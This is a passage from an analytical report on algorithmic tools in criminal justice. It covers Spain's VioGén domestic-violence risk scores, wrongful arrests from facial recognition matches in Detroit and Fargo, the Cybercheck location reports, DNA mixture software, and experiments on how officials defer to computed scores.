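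An older figure is less favourable. AlgorithmWatch cites a leaked judicial document about 15 women who died in 2014 after reporting their attackers. Fourteen of them (93%) had been at the lowest risk levels, almost exactly the share of all active cases at those levels a year later. Fifteen deaths are too few to prove much, but they give no sign that the score could at that time identify the women in mortal danger.

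In 2019 the ministry added a second calculation, the H-scale, meant to identify possible homicides. It can raise the risk level automatically and add a warning for the judge. According to the developers' results, cited by Eticas, the scale flagged 84% of the women who were killed (its recall) and 40% of those who were not. Of all the women it flagged, 19% were killed (its precision). For these figures to be consistent, about one woman in ten in the study must have been a homicide victim. The ministry puts the share at about 0.03% among all women who have reported violence since 2007. At that rate, about one in 1,600 women flagged by the scale would be a homicide victim. A warning this imprecise can still be useful if it only prompts a judge to order a fuller assessment.

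### The ministry's defence

The ministry told the Times that homicide is too rare to predict accurately, and the H-scale arithmetic supports that claim. The ministry also objected to the analysis of the 98 deaths, because some happened more than a year after the first assessment and in others the killer was a different partner. Both objections are reasonable, but the ministry has refused to release the risk levels for all 247 women killed after an assessment since 2007. Those data would allow a better analysis.

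The ministry's strongest claim, that VioGén has reduced violence, is very contestable. Repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007, and the ministry calls the software's contribution an "incontestable fact". But policing, the courts and public attitudes have all changed over the same period, and if more women now report violence early, the rate of repeat attacks will fall even if the software does nothing. Juanjo Medina, a criminologist who has studied the system, told AlgorithmWatch in 2020 that it was among the best available and told the Times four years later that its effectiveness was still unclear, and both may well be true.

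There is still a good case for such a system. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who has advised the ministry on VioGén, gives the example of a young, inexperienced officer who meets a victim late at night. A fixed list of questions makes it less likely that the officer will forget to ask about threats or weapons. Ángeles Carmona, who led a judicial body on domestic violence, recalls a man in Seville who wore an electronic wristband after VioGén rated him at high risk of attacking again. The police saw the wristband's signal moving quickly towards the victim's home and broke in just before he could suffocate her with a pillow.

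### An audit without the data

Eticas, the firm that later reviewed Avon and Somerset's models for WIRED, offered to audit VioGén for free. The ministry never accepted the offer or supplied its data, so Eticas audited the system from outside. It interviewed 31 women, found through a survivors' charity, and surveyed seven lawyers.

More than 80% of the women described problems with the questionnaire, and 35% had never learned their risk level. One had an anxiety attack while answering the questions and went to hospital. Another said that police in one city refused her complaint and told her to go back to her own country. Police in a second city accepted it, and the software rated her at high risk. These accounts show how a score can go wrong before the software calculates it, but not how often this happens. Women in contact with a charity may have had worse experiences than most, and Eticas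 acknowledges that its sample is not representative.

Its statistical work has a more serious weakness. Of 126 women killed between 2009 and 2019 after reporting violence, Eticas counted 71 as "false negatives" because they had no protection order. But judges decide on these orders, and they can refuse one to a woman with a high VioGén score or grant one to a woman with a low score. The 71 make up 56% of the total, the same share as in the Times analysis, but this is a coincidence, since the Times counted low scores rather than missing court orders.

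Eticas also reports that women without children received lower risk scores, but it had data only on court orders, not on individual scores. Six of the 21 childless women had an order, compared with 48 of the 100 mothers, and a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Even if the gap is real, it could be because judges are more willing to protect mothers.

The audit is more convincing about how the developers set the cut-offs. They wanted few dangerous cases in the lowest group, but they also considered how much protection the police could provide. A woman's level therefore depended partly on police resources. Eticas goes too far when it says that the system assigns only as many extreme scores as police resources allow, because the cut-offs don't change from day to day. The audit also recommends that officers write down their reasons for keeping a level as well as for raising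 it, which would make it much easier to tell whether they agreed with the score or kept it out of habit.

### Stefany González Escarraman

In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman, who was 26 and lived near Seville, told the police that her husband had punched her in the face and choked her. He had also thrown a kitchen ladle that hit their three-year-old child. The Times reports that police interviewed her for about five hours and VioGén then rated her risk as negligible.

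An officer decided how to mark each indicator, but the system calculated the rating, "negligible", using weights and cut-offs set by people who knew nothing about the woman. The officer could have raised the level but did not. It is unclear whether the officer agreed with the rating, deferred to it or never thought of changing it.

The next day Escarraman went to court with a black eye to ask for a restraining order. The judge could have granted one regardless of the score, but refused, citing it and her husband's lack of a criminal record. If the form already covered his record, as the later H-scale did, the judge counted it twice.

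About a month later her husband stabbed her to death in front of their children. Both the officer and the judge had the power to protect her, but each could believe that someone else had judged the risk properly. The officer may have thought that a judge would check the result, while the judge treated it as a police assessment of the danger.

Her family won a case against the state in 2020 for failing to assess the risk adequately and protect her. This is probably the judgment of 30 September 2020 that Estévez Mendoza discusses, in which Spain's National Court ordered the Interior Ministry to pay compensation for a "calculation error". Even if the software added up the answers correctly, the mistake could have been in the answers, the weights or the officer's decision to leave the risk level unchanged. The ministry had to answer for the result, but the payment didn't settle who was to blame.

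In another case, Itziar P., a psychologist in Castellón, reported her husband's threats in 2018, and VioGén rated the risk as low. According to AlgorithmWatch, she asked a court to stop him from seeing their two daughters, and the judge refused, partly because of the low score. Seven months later he killed both girls. The score was designed to estimate the danger to their mother, not to them, and the ministry did not add a warning for children at risk until 2019.

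A low score can also do harm even when a judge grants protection. Lobna Hemid obtained a restraining order in January 2022, a few days after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. Her family and friends say he largely ignored the order. Her brother-in-law says he asked her lawyer for help and was told that the police would do nothing because her risk score was low. Her husband killed her seven weeks after the beating.

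### The 2025 overhaul

The government announced VioGén 2 in January 2025, and officials described it as a long-planned update. The software can no longer rate a woman's risk as negligible. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad says the term "negligible" had become misleading because some women in that category suffered further attacks, a few of them serious. Officers must also enter more information and tell each woman her risk level and the main reasons for it.

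Under the old rules, as Martinez, Garcia and colleagues describe them, police reassessed women at negligible risk within 90 days and women at low risk within 60. Both groups now count as low risk, but police may still wait 90 days to reassess a woman if no court measures are in force. A woman without court measures who would have counted as low risk under the old rules may therefore wait a month longer for her next assessment.

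Merging the two groups also makes it harder to judge results since the overhaul. If the two groups are about as large as they were in 2021, the rate of reported further harm among "low-risk" women would drop from 14% to about 11% even if no woman were safer. A fair comparison would first combine the two groups in the data from before the overhaul.

Officers can still only raise the level, and the assessment rules don't require them to explain why they left it unchanged. The order also states that the system uses no machine learning, although officials had told the Times in 2024 that they were exploring it.

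### The Basque police's scale

The Basque police have used a simpler tool, the EPV, since 2009. Its designers studied 1,081 men whose partners had reported them, 269 of whom the police classed as severely violent, and chose the 20 questions that best separated those 269 from the rest. *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2022) recalculates the results at the recommended cut-off of 10 points. The EPV identified 129 of the severe cases and missed 140, and it wrongly flagged 151 of the other 812 men.

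Its accuracy was 73.1%, slightly worse than the 75.1% that a rule flagging nobody would have achieved. A cut-off of 8 would have caught about 175 severe cases but wrongly flagged about 284 others. These results come from the sample used to design the scale, which its developers revised in 2010, so they don't show how it performs in use. They also concern violence that had already happened, which is easier to recognise than future violence.

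Courts receive EPV scores, as they do VioGén's. One Basque judge told Valdivia and colleagues about a low score in a case that seemed highly dangerous. The man had been stalking his former wife and their daughter, walking around their home and ringing the entryphone, but the scale had no question about stalking. The judge tried repeatedly to find out how the police had reached the score and never got an answer, although the scale's designers had published its questions and error rates years earlier.

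## Facial recognition and Cybercheck: computed matches treated as identification

A VioGén score concerns a man the police can already name, whereas detectives use a face search when they have a picture of an offender but no name. The software lists people who look similar, and American police have repeatedly arrested innocent people from such lists.

### From a photograph to a list of candidates

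*Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2023) explains how a facial recognition search works. It was written for a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020. A user uploads a picture, called the probe image. The software finds the face, adjusts the picture's size and quality, and converts the face into a template, a list of numbers describing its features. It then compares this template with the template of every photo in the database, gives each pair a match score, and lists the highest scores first.

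Roughly speaking, many systems calculate the score by multiplying each number in one template by the corresponding number in the other and adding the results. Real templates contain hundreds of numbers, but if the offender's had only two, 0.6 and 0.8, and a stranger's had 0.8 and 0.6, the score would be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. An identical template would score 1. The 0.96 is easily misread as a 96% chance that the photos show the same person, but the calculation doesn't account for how many other people have similar faces.

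Some police software encourages the mistake of treating a computed match as an identification. An expert declaration published by NACDL (2019), the American association of criminal defence lawyers, describes systems that display results such as "Match 96.03%" and others that show a whole number with no stated maximum. King says no single score counts as a match across all algorithms, because each developer uses different mathematics.

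An agency can set the software to show only candidates above a similarity threshold, or to show a fixed number of candidates. The choice matters most when the offender isn't in the database. A test report by Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) explains that an accurate system with a suitable threshold should then return nobody. A system set to return 243 faces would return the 243 most similar ones, all belonging to other people.

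### Why a larger database produces better lookalikes

Suppose that each person in the database has one photo and that one stranger in a million scores above the threshold. Suppose also that the offender is in the database in 80% of searches and, when present, scores above the threshold 90% of the time. These figures are invented.

| People in the database | Correct candidates per 100 searches | Wrong candidates per 100 searches | Share of candidates who are correct |
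|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 72 | 1 | 99% |
| 1 million | 72 | 100 | 42% |
| 49 million | 72 | 4,900 | 1.4% |

Every candidate in the table passed the same threshold, but a candidate from the small database is almost certainly the offender, while one from the largest is almost certainly someone else. A bigger database is more likely to contain the offender, but even if it always did, the share in the last row would rise only to 1.8%.

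A stricter threshold would remove many of the wrong candidates but would also miss more offenders. The wrong candidates who remained would be the most convincing ones. The closest lookalike among 49 million strangers resembles the person in the image far more than the closest among 10,000. A detective who checks the result by eye is judging facial resemblance, as the software did, so the closer the lookalike, the less likely the detective is to catch the error.

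In practice, error rates depend heavily on the quality of the picture. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches can be almost perfectly accurate in ideal conditions, but police often have only degraded surveillance images. Error rates also depend on who is in the picture. Williams's lawyers cite tests published in 2019 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which false matches were most common for West African, East African and East Asian faces. False match rates differed by a factor of up to 100 between countries. Algorithms have improved since, but those tests used good photographs, whereas Williams's case began with a bad one.

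### Robert Williams and the ninth candidate

In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The cameras did not record his face clearly. Five months later, a Detroit detective asked for a face search, and the Michigan State Police searched about 49 million images, including current and expired driving licence photos.

The state police used two algorithms, and each returned 243 photos. Williams's expired licence photo came ninth on one list and did not appear on the other. His current licence photo was in the same database but appeared on neither list. A separate search of an FBI system returned nobody. These results were poor support for an arrest, although they did not prove Williams was innocent, because a bad picture can also make software miss the right person.

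The facial recognition software ranked eight other photos above Williams's, and a human analyst chose his from the list. Detroit officers later said that the computer got it wrong, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union and its partners filed for Williams.

The complaint is one side's account, though King's report supports much of it. These two documents and Kovera's (2023) *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues*, also written for Williams's lawyers, show how many people could have stopped the arrest.

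| Person | What they did | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Levan Adams, first detective | Requested the search | Sent a dark, blurry still in which a cap hid part of the face |
| Rathe Yager and Detroit's intelligence unit | Passed the request to the state police and the result back | Made no comparison of their own |
| Jennifer Coulson, state police analyst | Compared the two faces and recorded that the image was poor and eight features were hidden or obstructed | Still reported Williams as a lead, without the score or the other candidates |
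| State police supervisor | Approved the comparison | Did so four minutes after receiving it |
| Donald Bussa, second detective | Prepared a photo line-up and requested a warrant | Did not check where Williams had been, or ask about the score |
| Steve Posey, detective | Ran the line-up | Let Bussa, who knew which photo was the suspect's, stay in the room |
| Katherine Johnston, security contractor | Chose Williams after seven minutes | Had seen the thief only on video |
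| Ray Saati, sergeant | Approved the warrant request | Worked in timekeeping and had no investigative experience |
| Prosecutor and magistrate | Authorised the warrant | Did not have the video or know that Johnston was not an eyewitness |

Police arrested Williams in January 2020 in front of his wife and two young daughters. Nobody asked him for an alibi, although he had been driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft. The next day he held the surveillance picture beside his face, and the officers interviewing him realised he was not the thief. They said they had no authority to release him, so he waited about eight more hours, spending some 30 hours in custody in total.

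### Why the line-up added so little

A line-up can be good evidence when a witness remembers the offender and the police suspect somebody for an unrelated reason, such as a fingerprint. If the witness then picks the suspect, two separate pieces of evidence support the identification. In Williams's case, the police's suspicion and the witness's choice both came from the same blurry picture. The software had selected faces that resembled it, and Johnston, who brought a copy with her, chose the face in the line-up that resembled it most. Police had found the other five photos without a face search, so Williams's photo was likely to be the closest match.

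In an experiment Kovera describes, people looked at a man standing in front of them and tried to find him among ten photos. When his photo was included, 66.9% chose it. When it was not, 37.8% still chose somebody.

If those wrong choices were spread evenly, about 3.8% of participants would choose each innocent person. Participants would then be about 18 times as likely to choose a guilty suspect as an innocent one (66.9 divided by 3.8). But if the innocent suspect was a computer-selected lookalike who drew all the wrong choices, they would be only 1.8 times as likely to choose a guilty suspect. If a suspect had a 10% chance of guilt before the line-up, being chosen would raise that to about 66% in the first case and 16% in the second. This calculation is not Kovera's, and the second case assumes the worst about the lookalike, but the result for a real line-up of this kind could easily be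 closer to 16% than to 66%.

Police had also told Johnston that facial recognition had produced a suspect. Kovera says Bussa told Johnston this, while the complaint says Posey did. In another experiment that Kovera cites, witnesses to a staged crime viewed a line-up without the culprit. When the instructions implied that he was there, 78% picked somebody, compared with 33% of those told he might not be.

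### Who answered for the arrest

At a public meeting in July 2020, Detroit's police chief, James Craig, called the case "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Another police official, Christopher Graveline, told the meeting that the warrant request had not disclosed that Johnston was working from video, and the city's lawyer said Detroit would concede liability.

Bussa is only partly a moral crumple zone, because he knew that Johnston was no eyewitness and left this out of the request, which deprived the prosecutor and magistrate of their best reason to refuse. But according to the complaint, the department had not trained him as a detective. Bussa had also handled the case of Michael Oliver, whom police arrested in July 2019 after another false match and another line-up. Oliver had tattoos all over his arms, and the man in the video had none.

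Coulson, the state police analyst, was more guarded. In a deposition published by the ACLU (2023), a lawyer asked whether the search had identified Williams as an investigative lead. "I wouldn't use that wording, but yes," she replied. Her report had stated in capital letters that it was not a positive identification or grounds for arrest.

Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 plus legal fees, White (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. No court ruled on who was at fault. The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) ended the case by agreement, and the settlement says it is not an admission of liability.

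It is unclear whether anybody was disciplined. In the ACLU's *The videotaped deposition of Det. Donald Bussa* (2022), Bussa, who was still a detective, said internal affairs had investigated him. The prosecutor had dropped the charge against Williams but could bring it again, and later said this might happen if a witness from the store identified him, according to Criminal Legal News.

### Detroit's new rules

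The settlement's rules cover most of the failures in the table. Detroit police may search for a face only when investigating serious violence or a first-degree home invasion, so the theft of a watch no longer qualifies. Examiners must reject unsuitable pictures. Two examiners and a supervisor must approve any lead, and their report must disclose how many other photos of the same person were in the database. Such a report on Williams would have shown that the search had not returned his newer photo.

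The most important changes apply after the face search. Police need independent evidence against a suspect before they hold a line-up, and a face search and a line-up can never justify an arrest on their own. Only somebody who saw the offender in person may view the line-up. The officer showing the photos must not know which one is the suspect's, and nobody may tell the witness about the face search. Two senior officers must approve the arrest or warrant request in writing. Misuse of the technology is grounds for dismissal.

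Detroit had relied on a weaker version before, a September 2019 policy that banned searches for non-violent thefts and required extra reviewers. The policy came into force more than three months before Williams's arrest, but nobody applied it to existing warrants. Craig said in 2020 that it would have prevented the arrest if the department had adopted it sooner. The department later gave a different chronology, telling Michigan Public that it had created its specific policy after the incident (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024).

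The 2019 policy also failed to prevent the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff in February 2023. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) says that all of Detroit's known wrongful arrests based on facial recognition involved a line-up containing the computer's candidate. The policy required more signatures for a search, but this did not address the problem with line-ups. According to MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*, the department changed its line-up rules after Woodruff's arrest.

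There is weak evidence that the newer rules work. A list of American wrongful arrests compiled by the ACLU of Georgia includes six after Woodruff's, and Detroit police made none of them. But known cases are so rare that a few years without one could be luck, and Detroit may also be running fewer searches. The settlement required an audit of arrests and warrants from 2017 to August 2023 that followed a face search. Its results would be much more useful because they would show how often police had acted without independent evidence. The federal court can enforce the settlement until June 2028.

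### Angela Lipps and the photo on the fake ID

Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake ID cards to take money from banks in and around Fargo. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photo from one of the cards through Clearview AI, a commercial face-search service, which returned a social-media picture of Lipps.

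The thief could have put a stranger's picture on the fake card, so the software might have correctly matched the photo even though the police misidentified the thief. Fargo's detectives assumed that the neighbouring police had searched for the woman in the surveillance footage. In FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*, Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, says they "assumed wrongly".

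According to Lipps's lawsuit, the West Fargo investigator had the first chance to stop the error and took it. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* reports that West Fargo declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match. One of its captains called facial recognition "close to a last-ditch effort".

Lucas Heck, the Fargo detective, sought a warrant. He seems to have compared the match with Lipps's social media and driving licence photo. This compared Lipps with herself or with another lookalike picture, and could not show where she had been. Her lawsuit says he did not check her travel or bank records and overlooked a tattoo on her neck that the woman in the footage did not have. Heck and the city deny that he failed to investigate further.

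A North Dakota judge signed the warrant on 1 July, and US Marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July while she was looking after a neighbour's children. IBTimes UK's *Grandma Jailed for 5 Months After Facial Recognition Error* reports that Tennessee authorities did not tell North Dakota until October that they were holding her. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail and says nobody interviewed her there. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that part of that time also involved unrelated probation violations, so the false match may not account for all of it.

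Lipps's lawyer in Fargo was the first person to check where she had been at the time of the thefts. Her bank records placed her in Tennessee. Prosecutors learned of this on 12 December, the charges ended on 23 December, and Lipps left jail the next day. She says in her lawsuit that by then she had lost her home, her car and her belongings.

Fargo police first said they had used the right safeguards. A week later, MPR News (2026) reported that Zibolski had apologised and admitted mistakes. Six days after that, Reason published *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). Both reports could be right if Zibolski expressed regret for the errors in public but did not apologise to Lipps herself. The department stopped using leads from West Fargo's system and added oversight of others, but it is unclear whether it disciplined anybody.

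Lipps sued Heck and the city for $10 million in September 2026. In their answer, described in Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, the defendants emphasise that other agencies ran the searches. They admit that Fargo police had no written policy or in-house training on facial recognition. They also claim immunity and say that any fault belongs to Lipps or to parties outside the city's control. No court has yet decided who was responsible, and the city has not agreed to pay her anything.

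It is hard to see what Lipps could have done wrong. The point about other agencies is stronger, but it also counts against Fargo. West Fargo supplied a lead that, according to the lawsuit, it judged too weak for a warrant. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports the complaint's allegation that West Fargo's own policy forbade officers to rely on a match alone. Fargo used the match but did not apply that policy.

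### The police case for searching

West Fargo's reported decision also supports the use of face searches. If a department drops a match when it finds nothing to support it, an innocent person who is wrongly matched loses only some privacy. A correct match can provide a lead in a case that has no others. In 2018, police in Maryland used a face search to identify the gunman who had killed five people at the *Capital Gazette* newspaper, because he would not give his name. He was already in custody, so they did not need the match to show that they had the right man.

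Banning the technology would also leave police relying on witnesses, who are often wrong. Kovera cites studies of nearly 17,000 real witnesses in which almost 40% of those who picked someone from a line-up chose a person known to be innocent. A detective who starts with a face search and then finds a fingerprint or phone record may well have a stronger case than one who starts with a witness.

At least 16 people in the United States are known to have been wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match, according to Clare Garvie of the Policing Project. The number is small if police have run hundreds of thousands of searches, but it is surely an undercount, because some defendants never learn that police used a face search, and an ACLU lawyer says officers sometimes avoid recording it. Nobody can calculate the precision of the practice as a whole without knowing how many searches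 led to correct arrests.

Getting officers to treat a match as only a lead is difficult. Michigan's report carried a warning in capitals, but Bussa still told the prosecutor that the search had produced a "hit". A rule that requires separate evidence, such as Detroit's, is more likely to work than a warning, because a supervisor can check whether the evidence exists.

### Cybercheck's percentages

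Cybercheck, a product of the Canadian company Global Intelligence, generated reports that placed suspects' devices near crime scenes and stated how accurate the finding was. Williams could hold a photo next to his face, but a suspect named by Cybercheck had nothing comparable to show a jury. Police could buy the reports for as little as $309 a case, according to WIRED. By 2023, agencies had used the software in nearly 8,000 cases across 40 states, according to an NBC News article archived by the AI Incident Database.

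Adam Mosher, the company's founder, said the software searched public information online, such as social media profiles and email addresses, and was more than 90% accurate. He testified that the process was fully automated. He also said the software did not need to show how it reached its findings, because a skilled investigator given the report would "come up with the exact same results", as WIRED quotes him.

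Some investigators who tested that claim couldn't reproduce the results. The AI Incident Database records that Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation ended a $30,000 contract after receiving email leads that it could not verify. Yakima County in Washington stopped using Cybercheck because of numerous inaccuracies. The supposed sources were also a problem, because Cybercheck reported that a device had contacted a particular wireless network, which is not normally public information. The company did not address this point when WIRED asked for its response. An employee said that police worked with industry analysts and open-source intelligence experts who replicated its findings by hand, and that cases went ahead only on verified evidence.

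Supporting a claim that a tool is right 93% of the time requires testing it on people whose whereabouts are known and counting the mistakes. Nobody had independently tested Cybercheck in this way. Even if the 93% figure were correct, it would not be the chance that the suspect was at the scene, because that also depends on how many innocent people the search covered.

The case of Phillip Mendoza shows how little Cybercheck's precise accuracy figures meant. Mendoza was a suspect in a shooting in Akron, Ohio, on 2 August 2020. According to the AI Incident Database, Cybercheck placed him at the scene with a stated accuracy of 93.13%, but on 20 August, 18 days after the shooting. The company later produced a corrected report with the right date. That correction needs an explanation, because it brought the report into line with the prosecution's case.

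Adarus Black is serving a life sentence for a drive-by murder in the same county. Prosecutors had no direct evidence that he was there, according to The Week's *Questions arise over the use of an AI crime-fighting tool*, which draws on reporting by Business Insider. Mosher testified that Cybercheck put Black's phone within a few feet of the scene with over 90% accuracy. Jurors later said they would not have convicted him without this evidence. The company says police should treat Cybercheck's results as leads and check them by other means, but in this case the result was used in place of other evidence.

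Defence lawyers asked for the software's code and accused Mosher of lying under oath about his expertise and how the technology had been used. Judges in several cases barred the evidence, according to *An AI tool used in thousands of criminal cases*, Best of AI's summary of NBC's report. In New York, state police cited Cybercheck in 2023 when they charged Edward Holley with the 2003 murder of Megan McDonald. For *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police*, Gomez (2024) obtained messages showing that a police investigator and Mosher both knew of the prosecutors' concerns.

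Most of the detailed reporting dates from 2024. It is unclear how many convictions that relied on Cybercheck still stand in 2026, or whether prosecutors have reviewed the thousands of cases in which police used it without presenting it in court.

### DNA mixtures: a tested number with disputed code

Software for analysing DNA mixtures also produces numbers that a jury can't check by eye, but scientists have tested it far more thoroughly. When a sample contains DNA from several people, programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele compare two explanations of it:

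likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed / probability of the same results if an unknown person contributed instead

A ratio of one million means that the results are a million times as probable on the first explanation. Reading it as million-to-one odds that the suspect contributed repeats the prosecutor's mistake in *People v. Collins*. If the contributor could equally be any of ten million people, a ratio of one million raises the chance that the suspect contributed to only about 9%. Such a ratio can still be very strong evidence, because other evidence usually greatly reduces the number of possible contributors.

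Laboratories can test these programs on DNA mixtures they make themselves. In 2018 Jo-Anne Bright and colleagues, including STRmix's developers, published results from 31 laboratories and 2,825 mixtures with known contributors. Cybercheck never had this kind of evidence. Such tests are not conclusive, because a program may do well on typical mixtures and badly on tiny or degraded ones. A draft review by NIST in 2021 found too little public data for outsiders to judge how reliable the methods were.

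The choice of program can also affect the result. In a New York murder case in 2016, STRmix linked the defendant, Oral Hillary, to a DNA sample and TrueAllele did not. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory had not validated the program for its own use.

Good test results also don't rule out faults in the code. In 2015 the authorities in Queensland, Australia, disclosed that a programming error in STRmix had affected the ratios in 60 cases. TrueAllele's owner argued that its code was a trade secret and that validation studies were enough. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court disagreed and ruled that a murder defendant's experts could inspect the code under a confidentiality order.

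## Experiments on when people follow a score

Spanish police officers rarely changed VioGén's risk level, while many social workers in Bristol ignored the scores they were given. It is hard to tell from either case how much the score influenced anyone, because nobody recorded what the same people would have decided without it. Researchers can measure a score's influence by showing it to some people and not others, or by changing it while keeping the rest of the case the same.

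### Dutch officers and the escape route

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, gave 124 Dutch police officers short descriptions of a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. For each crime, the officers chose which of two places to block to stop the suspects escaping, and a mock AI system recommended one. The researchers knew from interviews which place police would normally choose. For example, cash-machine robbers usually flee in fast cars, so officers expect them to head for the motorway. The system recommended the expected place to some officers, chosen at random, and the other place to the rest. It sometimes added a brief reason.

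Officers rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7. Trust averaged 5.25 when the advice fitted police experience and 4.87 when it didn't. Officers who trusted the advice more were more likely to follow it. The brief reasons made no statistically significant difference to trust.

Selten and colleagues conclude that police are prone to confirmation bias and don't follow AI blindly. This pattern is a form of selective adherence, which means people follow a computer's advice mainly when it agrees with their existing beliefs.

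But trusting agreeable advice more can be rational. Suppose an officer is 80% sure that the robbers will take the motorway, and the system picks the right place 70% of the time. If it recommends the motorway, the chance that it is right is about 90%. If it recommends the other place, the chance is only about 37%. An unbiased officer should trust the first recommendation far more. The researchers could not separate bias from good judgement because they had invented the crimes, so there were no correct answers. They also collected answers from officers who saw no recommendation, which would have shown how police chose unaided, but left these out of the analysis.

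The participants were police officers doing a familiar task, so the study is more relevant to policing than most. But it was an online survey with nothing at stake, and the task, choosing which road to block, is different from deciding whom to suspect.

Selective adherence does more harm when the earlier belief is a stereotype. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked people in the Netherlands to make decisions about teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence in the file. Participants showed no sign of automation bias, as they followed the prediction no more readily when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

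The researchers then repeated the test with Dutch civil servants and did not find this pattern. They suspected that officials had become more alert to discrimination after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. If they are right, selective adherence depends partly on officials' recent concerns. The evidence for selective adherence is weaker among officials than among the general public.

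### What English officers say they do

Interviews can show how officers handle scores at work, although they rely on the officers' own accounts. For *Algorithmic policing*, Marciniak (2022) interviewed seven officers and managers in a medium-sized English force in 2018. The force's software scored every suspect and convicted offender in its database by multiplying the person's estimated risk of reoffending by a total for the harm of their past crimes. A murder added 100 points to the harm total and a burglary added 40.

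The officers first filtered the list, perhaps by neighbourhood or by who had just left custody. They already knew most of the people at the top, and they opened the case files on the others to see what had raised their scores. One woman was on the "most wanted" list because police had arrested her, along with more than 20 other people, during a murder inquiry. She was never charged, and officers removed her from the list. According to the force, only convictions and cases awaiting a court's decision counted towards the score, so her arrest should not have raised it.

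Scores also sometimes alerted police to a danger that officers had missed. In one case, a neighbour reported a threat between two brothers, and the officers who attended saw little cause for concern. The system later gave the case a very high score, and a colleague looked into why. The young man who had made the threat had a history suggesting that he might really stab his brother, so police put stronger safeguards in place.

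These are examples of sound use, but the interviewees came from a list of "power users", who were probably more enthusiastic and more skilled than their colleagues. Even they understood only in general terms how the software calculated the scores. *From satisficing to artificing*, Thea Snow's study based on interviews with public officials, suggests that the habit is common elsewhere. Most officials combined a tool with their own judgement, some avoided it, and few deferred to it. But people may be reluctant to admit deferring to a computer, and may not notice when they do.

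Marciniak's interviewees spoke more openly about blame. A chief inspector feared that something terrible would happen and someone would ask about the score, "It was there. Why didn't you do it?" At meetings about allocating resources, officers felt they had to justify ignoring a high score. The same inspector had enough staff to deal with only the top one or two people on the list, and chose between them on gut instinct.

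### Fingerprints and faces

A fingerprint database, like a face-search system, returns a ranked list of candidates for a human examiner to check. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) altered these lists and sent them to 23 qualified examiners as part of their normal casework. The examiners didn't know about the study, so they had no reason to be unusually careful.

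The researchers used 160 crime-scene marks of medium or low quality. For each mark they prepared several versions of the list, with the matching print at the top, near the top, near the bottom, at the bottom or missing. Each list had 10 or 20 candidates, and an examiner had to reach a conclusion about every candidate. The journal version, *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim, Fraser-MacKenzie and Walajtys, 2012), reports a total of 55,200 comparisons.

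The correct print's position in the list affected whether examiners missed it, especially when they spent little time on the comparison. When they matched a mark to the wrong person, they tended to choose somebody near the top, even if the correct print was further down. Raising or lowering the scores beside the matching prints had no effect on the examiners' decisions.

An examiner has good reason to look hardest at the top of a list, because in real casework the best candidate is usually there. The habit becomes dangerous when the person who left the mark isn't in the database, because the search still ranks someone first. Robert Williams was only ninth on one of the lists in Detroit, so a preference for the top candidate can't explain why the analyst chose him.

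Scores did affect how lay people compared faces. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), psychologists at Towson University showed 149 American adults a surveillance picture of a robber alongside public photographs of three lookalikes. They told participants that software had given the lookalikes confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84, but had assigned the scores at random.

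Participants rated how similar each face was to the robber's on a scale from 1 to 7. Whichever face had a score of 98 averaged 4.21, compared with 3.58 for a score of 90 and 3.20 for a score of 84. Nearly three-quarters of participants picked one of the three as the robber, although all three were presumably innocent and "none of them" was an option.

In a second task the psychologists replaced the scores with random biographical details. One man had supposedly committed similar crimes, another had been in prison at the time of the robbery and the third had served in the Coast Guard. Participants most often picked the man with the criminal past, and they also rated him as looking most like the robber. Their choice is partly reasonable, because a man in prison could hardly have committed the robbery, but a criminal record is no evidence of what someone looks like.

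These participants were not trained examiners, and only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes in a simple memory check afterwards. Professionals might be harder to sway, as the fingerprint examiners were. The difference could also be due to the type of score, since 98 out of 100 looks like near certainty, while a fingerprint system's score may mean little to anyone. In simulated searches with better pictures than police usually have, professional face examiners still made mistakes about 30% of the time, so they have good reason to doubt their own judgement, and a score could sway them.

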